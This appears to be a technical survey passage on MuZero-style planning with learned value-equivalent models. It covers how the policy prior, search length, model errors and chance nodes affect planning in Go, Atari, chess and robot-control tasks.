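The guarantee of optimal planning requires a model to predict value correctly for every deterministic policy, and an environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰ of them. A search must consider policies other than the behaviour policy to improve on it. In an Atari game with 18 actions, almost 1.9 million sequences of five actions are possible from any screen, and each recorded visit to that screen shows the result of only one. If training leaves out the best policy, a model can predict the values of the training policies perfectly and still lead the planner to a worse policy.

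Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by storing MuZero's earlier policies with their value functions and training the model to predict those values too. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured the gap and found that the model's value errors grow for action sequences that the behaviour policy is unlikely to choose.

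### How long the prior delays an unlikely move

The search does not evaluate all these sequences equally often, because the prior steers it. Take a position with two moves, L and R, with priors of 0.99 and 0.01. L's rescaled value is 1, the highest in the tree. The search hasn't tried R, which therefore counts as 0. With MuZero's constants, the search first tries R when

0.01 · c · √N > 1 + 0.99 · c · √N / (1 + N)

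At N = 4,800, c is 1.47 and √N is 69.3, so the left side is 1.017 and the right side is 1.021. The left side overtakes the right about 26 simulations later. MuZero uses 50 simulations per move in Atari and 800 in Go, so in a normal search it would never look at R. The delay depends strongly on the prior:

| Prior of R | Simulations before the first try |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 |
| 0.05 | about 290 |
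| 0.01 | about 4,800 |
| 0.001 | about 106,000 |

This calculation assumes that L's value stays at 1. If it were 0.5, the search would try R after about 1,600 simulations. The calculation also leaves out the exploration noise that MuZero adds to the root priors during its training games, which can make the search try R much earlier. Deeper in the tree, the delay is longer because N counts only the simulations that pass through a given node.

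Let L be the route through the door, which has a value of 0.66, and R the drive at the wall, which the model values at 0.81. Suppose the lowest value in the tree is 0. After the search first tries R, R's rescaled value is 1 and L's falls to 0.66/0.81, or about 0.81. If the model predicts 0.81 for R on every further visit, the search sends each new simulation to R. By about 9,700 simulations, R has more visits than L, and the robot will probably drive at the wall.

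If only the first prediction is too high and the positions after it have a value of 0, R's average falls to 0.27 after three visits and the search returns to L. A single bad prediction therefore has little effect on the search, but a consistent error misleads it once the search is long enough.

The prior thus delays model exploitation but doesn't rule it out. If 800 simulations take about a tenth of a second, a ten-second search in Go runs about 80,000, which is enough to try a move with a prior of 0.01. The prior is therefore a better explanation for the safety of short searches than of long ones.

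The policy target reinforces the delay. A move that the search never visits gets a target of zero, so its prior tends to shrink further. This keeps the search close to the moves in the training data, where the model is most accurate. It can also make the search miss a good move that the network has underrated from the start.

### The search as regularized policy optimization

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the selection formula approximately solves a known type of problem. Let y be the share of visits that each move receives, and A the number of moves. The visit shares come close to the y that maximizes

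Σ y·Q − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c · √N / (A + N)

The first term is the average value of the chosen moves. The second penalises departures from the prior. KL(P, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P·log(P/y) over all moves. It is zero when the shares equal the prior and grows as the search takes visits away from moves the prior favours. If the solution stayed the same throughout the search, and each move were credited with one extra visit, every move's share would be within (A − 1)/(A + N) of the solution. For A = 2 moves and N = 50 simulations, that is about 0.02.

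MuZero therefore does have a penalty, although it is not based on an estimate of the model's error as in MOPO. It is closer to BRAC-v, which penalizes departures from the behaviour policy. The weight λ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of simulations. In the exact solution, each move's share is λ·P/(α − Q), where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. With priors of 0.99 and 0.01, R gets half of the visits when its value exceeds L's by 1.96λ:

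| Simulations | λ | Lead that gives R half of the visits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 800 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 80,000 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

With 50 simulations, the search splits evenly only if the model overrates R by a third of the whole range of values, but with 80,000 simulations an error of 0.02 is enough. A longer search therefore relies less on the prior and more on the model's values, so smaller errors in those values can change its choice.

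Actual visit counts lag behind this solution. Suppose the search has tried R once in 50 simulations and found a value of 1, while L's value is 0. The exact solution immediately gives R 83% of the visits, but R's actual share is 4% (2 out of 52, counting the extra visit per move). Grill and colleagues see this lag as a weakness, and also that some moves aren't tried even once unless the search is large.

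They tested the exact solution in place of the visit counts, using a scaled-down MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pacman. With 5 simulations per move, the exact version learned faster and reached a much higher score, averaged over eight runs. From about 24 simulations per move, the two versions performed similarly. The exact version removes a delay that would also slow the search when R's high value is a mistake, but they measured only scores, not how often either version chose a move whose value the model had overestimated.

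## What tests of MuZero's learned model have found

The policy prior loses influence as the search grows, so errors in the model's values should do the most harm when MuZero searches far longer than it did in training.

### Searching longer than in training

In the Go test by Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero kept up with AlphaZero at up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as the 800-simulation searches it trained with. The paper's text includes no claim about longer searches. In *MuZero beats AlphaZero*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, one poster read the paper's graph as showing MuZero ahead from 0.1 to 20 seconds per move and AlphaZero ahead from 20 to 50 seconds (roughly 160,000 to 400,000 simulations). The poster also estimated that MuZero led by 174 Elo points at 800 simulations, which implies winning about 73% of games. If both readings are right, MuZero lost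 a clear lead as the searches grew, but they are one person's estimates from a printed curve.

Another forum user, lightvector, attributed the crossover to errors that build up in MuZero's hidden state. Each move the search looks ahead adds a pass through the dynamics network, and each pass makes the hidden state a slightly less accurate picture of the board, while AlphaZero's simulated board stays exact. The user thought AlphaZero would almost certainly pull further ahead with even more time. Nobody in the thread tested the explanation, but later studies did find that hidden states get worse with depth. Even if the explanation is right, MuZero's search held up until it was about 200 times as long as in training.

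In Atari, by contrast, MuZero's average score over 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, twice as many as in training. It then levelled off and fell a little in much longer searches. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues found a similar split with much smaller programs, trained with only 16 to 18 simulations per move. In Go on a 9-by-9 board and in Gomoku, where a player wins by getting five stones in a row, play kept improving as the search grew. In the Atari game Pong, the score stayed the same because the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, also Atari games, the score fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

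Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, increased the search to 625 simulations on seven tasks other than Go. The median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the number of simulations used in training. Scores rose slightly on two tasks and clearly fell on Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pacman.

### What search adds at play time

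A longer search can do little harm if the agent would play nearly as well without any search. To test whether it would, Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero in the usual way and then had it play from the prior alone. The table shows median results over ten training runs. The last column scales the scores so that an untrained agent is at 0% and the full MuZero is at 100%.

| Task | Without search | With search | Share of full performance |
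|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | 203 | 620 | 33% |
| 9×9 Go (games won against a strong amateur-level program) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 56% |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 692 | 788 | 88% |
| Sokoban (puzzles solved) | 0.85 | 0.97 | 88% |
| Ms. Pacman | 41,960 | 45,347 | 93% |
| Cheetah (running) | 840 | 886 | 95% |
| Minipacman | 300 | 310 | 97% |
| Hero (an Atari game) | 29,970 | 29,917 | 100% |

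Only Acrobot and Go depend heavily on search during play. The steady Atari scores in long searches are therefore weak evidence that the model is good, since a search that always returned the prior's most probable move would score almost as well. Go is a harder test of the model. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that, throughout training, longer searches improved play much more in Go than in Ms. Pacman.

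Most of the benefit of search came during training. Hamrick and colleagues started from a version that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets and chose its moves from the prior. Its median performance was 46.7% of the full MuZero's. Performance rose to 68.5% when they used the full search only for the policy targets, and to 66.7% when they used it only to choose moves in the training games. With both, the agent reached 90.3%, so search after training added only about a tenth of the full agent's performance.

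### How errors grow with depth

MuZero's loss does not require the dynamics network's predicted hidden states to match the encodings of real observations. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) compared the two on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Their model's hidden state had only four numbers, so they could project it into three dimensions and plot it.

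De Vries and colleagues took a successful drive and encoded every real observation along it. They then encoded only the first observation and let the dynamics network predict the rest from the same actions. The two paths should represent the same drive, but they diverged into different regions of the hidden space. The researchers saw this repeatedly in different experiments.

This does not necessarily make the predictions wrong, because the prediction network could learn to give both hidden states the same value. To see whether the mismatch mattered, the researchers added a penalty to MuZero's loss:

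penalty = ω · Σ ‖h(oₖ) − sₖ‖²

Here h(oₖ) is the encoding of the real observation after k steps, sₖ is the hidden state that the dynamics network predicts for that step, and ω sets the strength of the penalty. A second version instead trained an extra network to reconstruct the real observation from sₖ. On MountainCar, both versions learned faster than plain MuZero, and the first was the fastest, but all three reached the same final performance. Neither version helped on cart-pole, where plain MuZero solved the task in about 75% of runs and an AlphaZero-style agent with the true dynamics solved it in every run.

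De Vries and colleagues also "blindfolded" the trained agents on MountainCar by showing them the real state only at intervals, so that they had to rely on their own predictions in between. All versions still solved the task when they saw the real state every ten steps, although training had run the model forward only three steps at a time. With longer gaps most got worse, but one agent trained with the first penalty kept succeeding with gaps of up to 200 steps, the length of a whole episode. These results come from a single run of each version, but they show that plain MuZero's mismatched hidden states can still support good decisions for at least ten steps.

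He and colleagues measured errors in predicted reward instead of distances between hidden states. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, the value error is

| (r₀ + g·r₁ + … + gʰ⁻¹·rₕ₋₁) − (u₀ + g·u₁ + … + gʰ⁻¹·uₕ₋₁) |

where r is the true reward at each step and u the model's prediction. Suppose a pole earns 1 for each step that it stays up and falls after two steps, while the model predicts that it stays up for three. With Cart Pole's discount of 0.997, the error is 0.997², or 0.99.

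He et al. first tested each model on the policy that had collected its data, which should be the easiest case. Errors were close to zero one or two steps ahead and grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. They conclude that MuZero's training does not produce a fully value-equivalent model even for its own behaviour policy. At a horizon of 50 steps, the errors were much larger.

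To see this deterioration, Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into board positions or screen images. The decoder hardly changed playing strength. Its pictures showed what the hidden states still contained after 1, 5, 10 and 20 predicted steps.

In Go and Gomoku, the decoded stones stayed in the right places for several predicted steps, though some were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred first, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong. In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even without any predicted steps. The researchers also followed whole games from the opening position using predictions alone. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed close to the real ones throughout, while in Atari the predictions matched well only when they started five steps earlier. Hidden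 states were also worse for positions from early in training, which the final network no longer reached in its own games.

The decoder's loss encourages the hidden states to retain information about the position, and plain MuZero has no such loss. The decoded pictures may therefore make plain MuZero's hidden states look better than they are. For Atari, Guei and colleagues had to give the decoder's loss 25 times the weight it had in the board games, and they also added a penalty like the first one de Vries and colleagues used.

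### Why wrong values can still produce good moves

MuZero's search averages values, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. To test how much this helps, Guei and colleagues unrolled the model along real games and compared the average of its predicted values with the average of the values the network gives to the real positions.

In Go, the error in the average value over 15 or 30 unrolled positions was much smaller than the error in single values, apparently because the model overrated some positions and underrated others. For example, if the network gives four successive real positions a value of 0.5 and unrolling gives 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, the individual errors are as large as 0.3, but the average is still 0.5. Depths of 15 and 30 are roughly the average depths of the search tree with 400 and more than 10,000 simulations. In Gomoku the errors levelled off at about 0.2. In Pong averaging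 made almost no difference, since the values were consistently too high or too low, but the error stayed within a limited range.

The paper also argues theoretically that if every value is the true value plus an error, and the average error goes to zero as the search grows, the search eventually finds the best move. This is correct, but the measurements followed moves that players actually made, and errors may not cancel among the moves that a search picks because their predictions are high.

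Another of their tests examined the search tree itself, in Gomoku. The share of positions past the end of the game grew with the size of the search. The decoded boards became blurred in those positions and after illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point. But the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end of the game. In one tree, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the model still predicted a win for Black.

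### Moves the agent would not normally make

He and colleagues also tested how the value error depends on how likely a sequence of actions is under that policy. From each sampled state, they tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256, since the cart can only go left or right) and every sequence of four in the other two tasks. They ranked the sequences by how likely the policy was to choose them. In all three tasks, less likely sequences had larger errors, and the pattern became clearer with more training. He and colleagues think this may be because the policy had become more predictable, which left less variety in its data.

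Many of the unlikely sequences are ones no sensible agent would choose, so the study then tested better ones. It saved each agent's model and policy at several points in training and used each model to evaluate all the saved policies. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when they evaluated the better, later policies. A search that relies on such a model may therefore miss better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

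In the last experiment, He and colleagues tested the search itself. They gave all actions equal prior probabilities, which they call "free search", and compared the learned model with the true dynamics. To isolate the model, they also removed the value network's estimates. When the search reached a new state, they instead used the model to simulate random actions from there and added up the predicted rewards.

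| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prior | worked to some degree, far worse than with the true dynamics | failed completely | failed completely |
| With the prior | better than the prior alone, given enough simulations | better than the prior alone, given enough simulations | never better than the prior alone |

Even where search with the prior improved the policy, the gain was small compared with the gain from searching with the true dynamics. Jinke He and colleagues conclude that errors in the model limit how far MuZero can improve its policy by planning. They also suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a better way to represent values and policies.

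The experiment tests the model more harshly than normal MuZero play does. In Lunar Lander, the simulated runs could last up to 128 steps, although the model had trained on ten, and the model is least accurate on behaviour like random actions. In the same study, normal MuZero with its value network clearly beat the prior alone in all three tasks, including Breakout, so at least there the value estimates seem to provide much of the benefit. The study didn't test a board game, and its error measure would need changing for Go, because MuZero does not learn to predict rewards there.

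The results from Cart Pole do support the idea that the prior protects the search. After 2,000 training steps, the search with the prior stayed closer to the moves the network favoured, and had smaller value errors along its paths, than the search with equal probabilities.

Hamrick and colleagues found an even larger effect when they replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which expands every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the prior, passed the highest value up the tree instead of an average, and chose the action with the highest value. Performance fell sharply with any amount of search. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations evaluate each first action once, and choosing the one with the highest value was already much worse than following the prior.

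Performance also collapsed when the breadth-first search used the real simulator. Every position in the tree was then correct, so the mistakes must have come from the value estimates. Hamrick and colleagues think these estimates are least accurate after actions the policy rarely takes. The result resembles the edge-of-reach problem in offline learning, where training also failed with perfect dynamics. The experiment doesn't show how much each change to the search contributed, because the researchers removed the prior, the averaging and the choice by visit count at once.

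In another test, Minipacman agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes played in mazes of a different style. With the learned model, more search helped slightly up to 125 simulations, and then the score dropped sharply. With the simulator, which is a perfect model, the gains were larger, but the score still began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

### Error or exploitation?

These studies all found that MuZero's predictions get worse with depth. He and colleagues and Hamrick and colleagues also found that the prior keeps the search near moves that the networks can judge, but they differ on how much a better model would help. On familiar tasks, Hamrick and colleagues found a median gain of only about 2 percentage points from using the real simulator, although Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled with 625 simulations. Part of that increase may come from the simulator's state including when the ghosts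 will become dangerous again, which the agent can't see. He and colleagues found a much larger gap between the learned model and the true dynamics, probably because they removed the value network. Hamrick and colleagues kept it, so their model didn't have to simulate as far ahead.

None of the studies measures model exploitation directly. He et al. measured the size of the model's errors but not their direction, so their results do not show which action sequences the model overrated and which it underrated. Their Cart Pole test comes closest because it measured errors on the paths the search chose, but it also left out direction. Guei et al. mostly compared squared errors, which also omit direction. They did find a consistent bias in Pong, but it would do no harm if it were the same for every move.

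The falling scores in long Atari searches are consistent with exploitation. But Minipacman scores also fell with the real simulator, so a decline alone does not show that the dynamics network is at fault. MuZero's parity with AlphaZero at ten seconds per move also does not show that its search never exploited the model. MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero at the start, and it could have lost some games to model errors and made up for them with better judgement elsewhere.

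The method that exposed adversarial plans in CEM would also work on MuZero. Researchers could stop its search after 800, 8,000 and 80,000 simulations from the same Go position, find the cases where the longer search changed the move, and have a strong program that uses the exact rules judge both moves. If the later move was often worse, and MuZero had given it a higher value, the search would have exploited the model. If both programs rated the later move higher and it still lost, the value estimates would be at fault.

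## Value-equivalent models outside board games

MuZero trains on nearly the same objective in every domain, yet long searches remained strong in Go and stopped helping in Atari. Predicting only rewards, values and moves may therefore not be enough to prevent model exploitation. Researchers have since used models trained this way to play games of chance, to learn from fixed or very small datasets, and to control simulated robots.

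### Planning as if luck were a choice

MuZero's dynamics network returns exactly one hidden state for each action. That suits Go, where a move has only one result, but not a game with dice.

Suppose people block the wheeled robot's shortcut half the time, and the robot can see whether the way is clear only after it has entered. If the way is clear, it drives forward to a dock worth 1. If not, it turns back and takes a detour worth 0.3. The shortcut is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the robot should take the usual route, which is worth 0.8.

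MuZero overvalues the shortcut if it trains on recordings of a robot that always makes the right choice after entering. The model receives the observation from before the shortcut and the actions "enter" and "forward", but not what the robot saw in between. The robot drove forward only when the way was clear, so the model learns that "enter, forward" always earns 1. The search can always choose "forward" after "enter", so it values the shortcut at nearly 1, even though the robot can't control whether anyone is in the way.

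A longer search makes this worse. The recorded robot drove forward half the time, so the prior for "forward" is 0.5. A search that splits its visits evenly gets the correct value of 0.65, but its estimate rises as it shifts visits towards "forward". Once "forward" has more than about 71% of the visits, the shortcut looks better than the usual route.

New experience doesn't correct this error, as it would a false belief about a wall. Whenever the robot enters and meets a person, it turns back, so "enter, forward" still succeeds every time it is recorded. Recordings of random actions would remove this bias but introduce another. If driving at a person earns 0, "forward" would then be worth 0.5 on average, and the model would value the whole shortcut at 0.5. That is too low, because the robot can look first and then decide, a plan that a tree with one outcome per action can't represent.

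### Chess with the opponent's moves hidden

Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, tested this weakness in chess. They trained two versions of MuZero on about 3.5 million recorded games between people. One planned over both players' moves, as usual. The other received only the player's own moves, so the opponent's replies became an unpredictable part of the environment. Each version played 200 games against the chess program Stockfish at a reduced skill level.

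The version without the opponent's moves played far worse, and even worse with more simulations. Ozair and colleagues blame the model's failure to account for the randomness that the hidden replies introduce. The shortcut example suggests how this could happen. In recorded games, when a player attacks the queen and then captures it, the opponent has usually missed the threat, so the model would predict that the attack wins the queen.

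Their remedy adds a network that compresses whatever the player could not have predicted about the next position into a discrete code. The search tree then alternates between the player's moves and these codes. At a code, the search can follow the learned probabilities (neutral) or favour codes that are good (cooperative) or bad (adversarial) for the player. In the shortcut example, plain MuZero behaves much like a search in the cooperative setting.

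With the adversarial setting, the new agent played about as well as MuZero with both players' moves. It played worse with the neutral setting, and longer searches did not help. According to Ozair and colleagues, the neutral search plans against the average person in the recordings, who may play very differently from Stockfish. A model whose probabilities are right for its training data can therefore still mislead the planner when the opponent changes.

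Predicting whole observations does not solve the problem either. In the 3D environment DeepMind Lab, a deterministic network trained to predict the next video frame did much worse than models with random codes, because it predicted the average of all possible futures. The test somewhat favoured the random models because it scored the best of 1,000 samples.

### Stochastic MuZero

Antonoglou and colleagues (2022) extended MuZero to model chance events in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*. Their Stochastic MuZero splits each transition in two. The player's action leads to an afterstate, which in backgammon is the board after the move but before the next dice roll. A chance outcome then leads to the next state.

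The tree has a separate type of node for each half. At ordinary nodes, the search picks actions with MuZero's usual formula. At chance nodes, it draws an outcome from the learned probabilities, so it cannot favour lucky outcomes. In the shortcut example, "clear" and "blocked" would be two branches with half the visits each, and the search would choose an action separately in each, which gives 0.65.

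During training, an encoder network maps the later observation to one of a fixed number of outcome codes. Another network learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate. Unlike the chess model of Ozair and colleagues, Stochastic MuZero does not have to reconstruct the observation.

The main test was 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles and a new tile appears at random after each move. Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed plain MuZero and also beat the best earlier programs, which had access to the exact rules. In backgammon, it used a much smaller search than the Grandmaster setting of the program GNUbg, which examines several million positions per move, and still outperformed it. Its strength also grew with the number of simulations, whereas in chess with hidden replies, strength fell as simulations increased.

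In Go, Stochastic MuZero played as well as the original MuZero, and its learned distribution over chance outcomes collapsed to a single one. In backgammon, it learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. The model learned from training how much chance each game involves, but only because its designers had built it to represent random outcomes.

### Learning from recordings without a penalty

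When learning from fixed recordings, MOPO and similar methods subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) introduced MuZero Unplugged, which uses no such penalty and relies on Reanalyse, a procedure the original MuZero already used for part of its training. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it, Reanalyse picks stored states, runs a new tree search from each with the current networks, and trains on the new visit shares and values. The recorded actions and rewards stay the same.

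MuZero Unplugged takes all its training targets from Reanalyse and otherwise leaves the MuZero algorithm unchanged. It achieved the best overall results at the time on 46 Atari games from RL Unplugged, a standard set of recordings of an older agent, DQN.

This shows that a planner can learn well offline without estimating its model's errors, though it doesn't show why. The policy prior keeps each search close to familiar moves, but nothing keeps the prior close to the recorded actions. It learns from the last search and guides the next one, so over many rounds it can move far from them. The value targets stay closer to the recorded data because they include several real rewards from the recorded game. In an online experiment where 99.5% of the training data came from Reanalyse, targets with five recorded rewards gave a median score of 126.6% of human level on Atari, compared with 115.3% for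 targets taken from the search alone.

*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) examines when MuZero Unplugged performs poorly. It tests four suspected causes on BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks: recorded data that covers too little, random environments, a model whose design does not suit the data, and too little computing time for the search. The first three are problems with the model or its data that a longer search would not solve.

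The paper's alternative, ROSMO, keeps a learned model but replaces tree search with a single simulated step. For each action, it estimates the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour:

advantage = r + g·V(s′) − V(s)

ROSMO's model predicts the reward r and the next state s′. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high advantage, while a regularization term keeps it close to the recorded behaviour. On the Atari benchmark, ROSMO scored 43% higher than MuZero Unplugged. It took 1 hour to reach a normalized score of 150%, compared with 17.8 hours for MuZero Unplugged on the same hardware.

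ROSMO changes both the search and the regularization, so the 43% can't be credited to the short horizon alone. As with MBPO's one-step rollouts, a wrong prediction from a real state can still make a bad action look good. However, the ROSMO paper reports stable performance when the model is inaccurate.

### When rewards are scarce

EfficientZero, a 2021 successor to MuZero, learns Atari games from 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. With so little data, MuZero's training targets contain very little information. Suppose the robot has recorded 1,000 steps and reached the dock once. Then 999 of the rewards are zero, and early in training nearly all the value targets are close to zero too. A model that gives every position in the building the same hidden state would fit almost all of these targets but be useless for planning.

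The recorded observations contain much more information, because they change with every step. EfficientZero uses them in a consistency loss that pulls the hidden state predicted by the dynamics network towards the encoding of the real next observation. The penalty that de Vries and colleagues tested on MountainCar works in a similar way. A model could trivially minimize such a loss by encoding every observation identically, so EfficientZero adjusts only the predicted state and treats the real encoding as a fixed target.

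The consistency loss speeds up learning, as the penalty did on MountainCar, but it isn't clear that it protects against exploitation. *Procedural generalization by planning with self-supervised world models* adds a similar training signal to MuZero. Together with planning and more varied levels, this produced the best results at the time on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. The same combination helped less reliably on Meta-World, where the agent had to transfer what it had learned to new robot-arm tasks. The improvement on Procgen suggests that a value-trained model lacks some of what a planner needs.

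### Continuous actions and a policy that never acts

Tree search needs a list of actions, but a simulated humanoid may have 24 joint commands that can each take any value in a range. Even three settings per command give about 282 billion combinations. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues) therefore introduced Sampled MuZero, which searches over a small random sample of actions.

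Sampling changes how the prior protects the search. If the search draws 20 actions from the prior, and the prior gives a 1% chance to a group of actions that the model overrates, there is an 82% chance that the sample contains none of them. The search then can't choose one at that position, however long it runs. But if one appears and the search treats all 20 samples as equally likely, its prior becomes 0.05, so the search tries it much sooner than it would with a prior of 0.01.

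TD-MPC2, a leading agent for simulated robots, plans with MPPI instead of tree search. According to *Dream-MPC*, TD-MPC2 compares 512 action sequences three steps ahead, including 24 from its learned policy, and refines them six times or more. A learned value function estimates the return after the third step. Like MuZero, TD-MPC2 never reconstructs observations, but it trains with a consistency loss as well as reward and value losses, so it isn't purely value-equivalent.

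In TD-MPC2, the planner chooses the actions, but the value function estimates the value of a separate learned policy, π. Its training target for a step is r + g·Q(s′, π(s′)), where g is the discount factor. Suppose π would turn left at s′, the planner always turns right there, and Q values the left turn at 5 when its true value is 2. The target for the previous step is then too high by 3g. Because the agent never turns left there, it never observes an outcome that would lower the estimate. Offline agents face the same difficulty, but TD-MPC2 faces it despite being free to act in its environment.

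Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that TD-MPC2 overestimates values, especially on robots with many joints, and attributed this to the mismatch between planner and policy. *Dream-MPC* repeated the measurement on Dog Run, a running task for a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions. TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training, though by less than Lin and colleagues had found, and underestimated them by the end. The paper concludes that the mechanism may be more complicated than steady overestimation.

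The mismatch between policy and planner is visible in their scores. BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2, trains its policy to imitate the planner, and its value errors on Dog Run were smaller than TD-MPC2's. The table shows average returns (maximum 1,000 per task) over ten test episodes for each of three trained models.

| Agent | Humanoid Walk, policy alone | Humanoid Walk, with planner | Eight tasks, policy alone | Eight tasks, with planner |
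|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 142 | 899 | 367 | 657 |
| BMPC | 930 | 917 | 706 | 711 |

TD-MPC2 gains a lot from short-horizon planning with a largely value-trained model. But BMPC performs even better, and most of its skill is in its policy.

The value functions can also be too pessimistic. *Dream-MPC* trained TD-MPC2 without its planner and used its value functions to evaluate episodes of BMPC's much better policy. They gave nearly all the episodes the same value, which was far too low, apparently because the agent had never encountered such good behaviour. After training with the planner, the values were still too low, but by much less, so planning during training seems to have provided the missing experience.

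A penalty on disagreement among the value functions would not have corrected such pessimism. Adding one to TD-MPC2's planner after training lowered average performance on all three benchmarks tested. Disagreement did correlate with the value error for BMPC on Dog Run, with a rank correlation of 0.68 when the policy or MPPI chose the actions and 0.46 when the planner that *Dream-MPC* proposes chose them.

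### Dreamer, which reconstructs what it sees

The Dreamer agents use the older objective. Their world model learns to reconstruct each camera image from its hidden state and to predict the reward. A further loss term keeps the predicted hidden state close to the one the model infers after receiving the real image. In the version that *Dream-MPC* tested, the policy trains on 15-step rollouts inside the model, with a value function to estimate later rewards, and then acts without search.

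According to the argument for value equivalence, a model like Dreamer's wastes capacity on irrelevant detail, and its rollouts should be no safer to optimize against than those of other learned models. Dreamer still learns useful policies. Its rollouts are much shorter than the 50-step rollouts in which Berger and colleagues found overestimated rewards, and each starts from a state the agent has actually visited.

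*Dream-MPC* found the small gap between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a two-link pendulum task, when it added its planner to Dreamer without an uncertainty penalty. That version's model learned by reconstruction, so a small gap does not require a value-equivalent model.

The result is weaker evidence about planning in general. The planner took just five action sequences from the policy and improved each with a single gradient step, which amounts to 75 model evaluations per decision and leaves little opportunity to find errors. The agent also scored only 147 out of 1,000 on this task, and a small gap between two low returns doesn't show what would happen if the model predicted a high one. Heavier searches with this type of model did worse on most tasks:

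| Method | Acrobot | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer's policy, no search | 134 | 751 | 182 | 575 |
| *Dream-MPC* planner | 147 | 836 | 298 | 632 |
| CEM combined with the policy | 12 | 674 | 43 | 638 |
| PlaNet (CEM without a policy) | 7 | 535 | 1 | 228 |

PlaNet evaluates its model 120,000 times per decision. On three of the four tasks, the cross-entropy method (CEM) did worse than the policy available to it, as it would if it were exploiting the model. But the researchers measured the gap between predicted and actual return only for their own planner, so CEM may have failed for other reasons, such as looking too few steps ahead.

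### The objective, the domain and the horizon

The chess experiment most clearly separates the effect of the training objective from that of the domain. Both versions of MuZero trained on the same games to predict moves and results, but only one received the opponent's moves as input. Longer searches made the other version play worse. Value-based training therefore does not protect a planner when the model's inputs leave out something that decides the outcome. Adding chance nodes helped both the chess agent of Ozair and colleagues, whose model reconstructs observations, and Stochastic MuZero, whose model does not.

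The evidence about the horizon is less clean but supports the same conclusion. ROSMO, TD-MPC2 and Dreamer have different objectives, but all three limit the model to between 1 and 15 steps and use a value function to estimate the return beyond that. None of them searches nearly as deeply as MuZero does in Go, so their success is little evidence of whether a value-trained model could withstand such a search in their domains.

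The objective clearly affects which information the model keeps. Leaving out irrelevant detail can save effort when there is plenty of data on one task. If rewards are few or the task is new, the model may lack information the planner needs, and both EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 add a consistency loss to keep more of it. None of these studies tested whether one objective makes a model harder to exploit, which would require training the same agent with each objective and executing its plans after increasingly long searches.

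## Why MuZero's search holds up better in board games

In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues were concerned that studies of planning with learned models contradicted each other. Long rollouts hurt MBPO, while MuZero kept getting stronger in Go as its search went deeper. The training objective does not seem to explain the difference, because MuZero trains in nearly the same way on Go and Atari, yet longer searches soon stopped helping on Atari. When Hamrick and colleagues retrained MuZero with observation reconstruction added to its objective, the overall pattern of their results did not change.

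The cause probably lies in the games, the search or the data. There are eight plausible explanations, and several could be true at once. Comparing Go with Atari and with robot tasks helps to assess them. A feature that Go shares with Atari can't by itself explain why long searches help in Go but not in Atari. If the robot tasks in the PETS and MBPO experiments lack a feature that Go has, its absence might explain why those methods need ensembles or short rollouts.

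### Rules that a network can learn exactly

A Go move adds one stone to the board and removes any stones it captures. The same move in the same position always has the same result. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so a slightly inaccurate prediction can still identify the right board. If a point is black and the network gives that a 90% probability, rounding gives the correct answer. A robot's joint angle can't be rounded this way, so if the model predicts 31.2 degrees and the true angle is 31.0, the next prediction starts from the wrong angle.

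MuZero's design also suits board games. In Go, the hidden state is a stack of 19-by-19 grids with one cell per point, and the dynamics network receives a move as a grid of zeros with a single 1 where the stone goes. In Atari, the representation network shrinks a 96-by-96-pixel screen to a 6-by-6 grid. Each cell covers a patch about 16 pixels wide, so the network has to encode a small ball's position within that patch in the cell's numbers.

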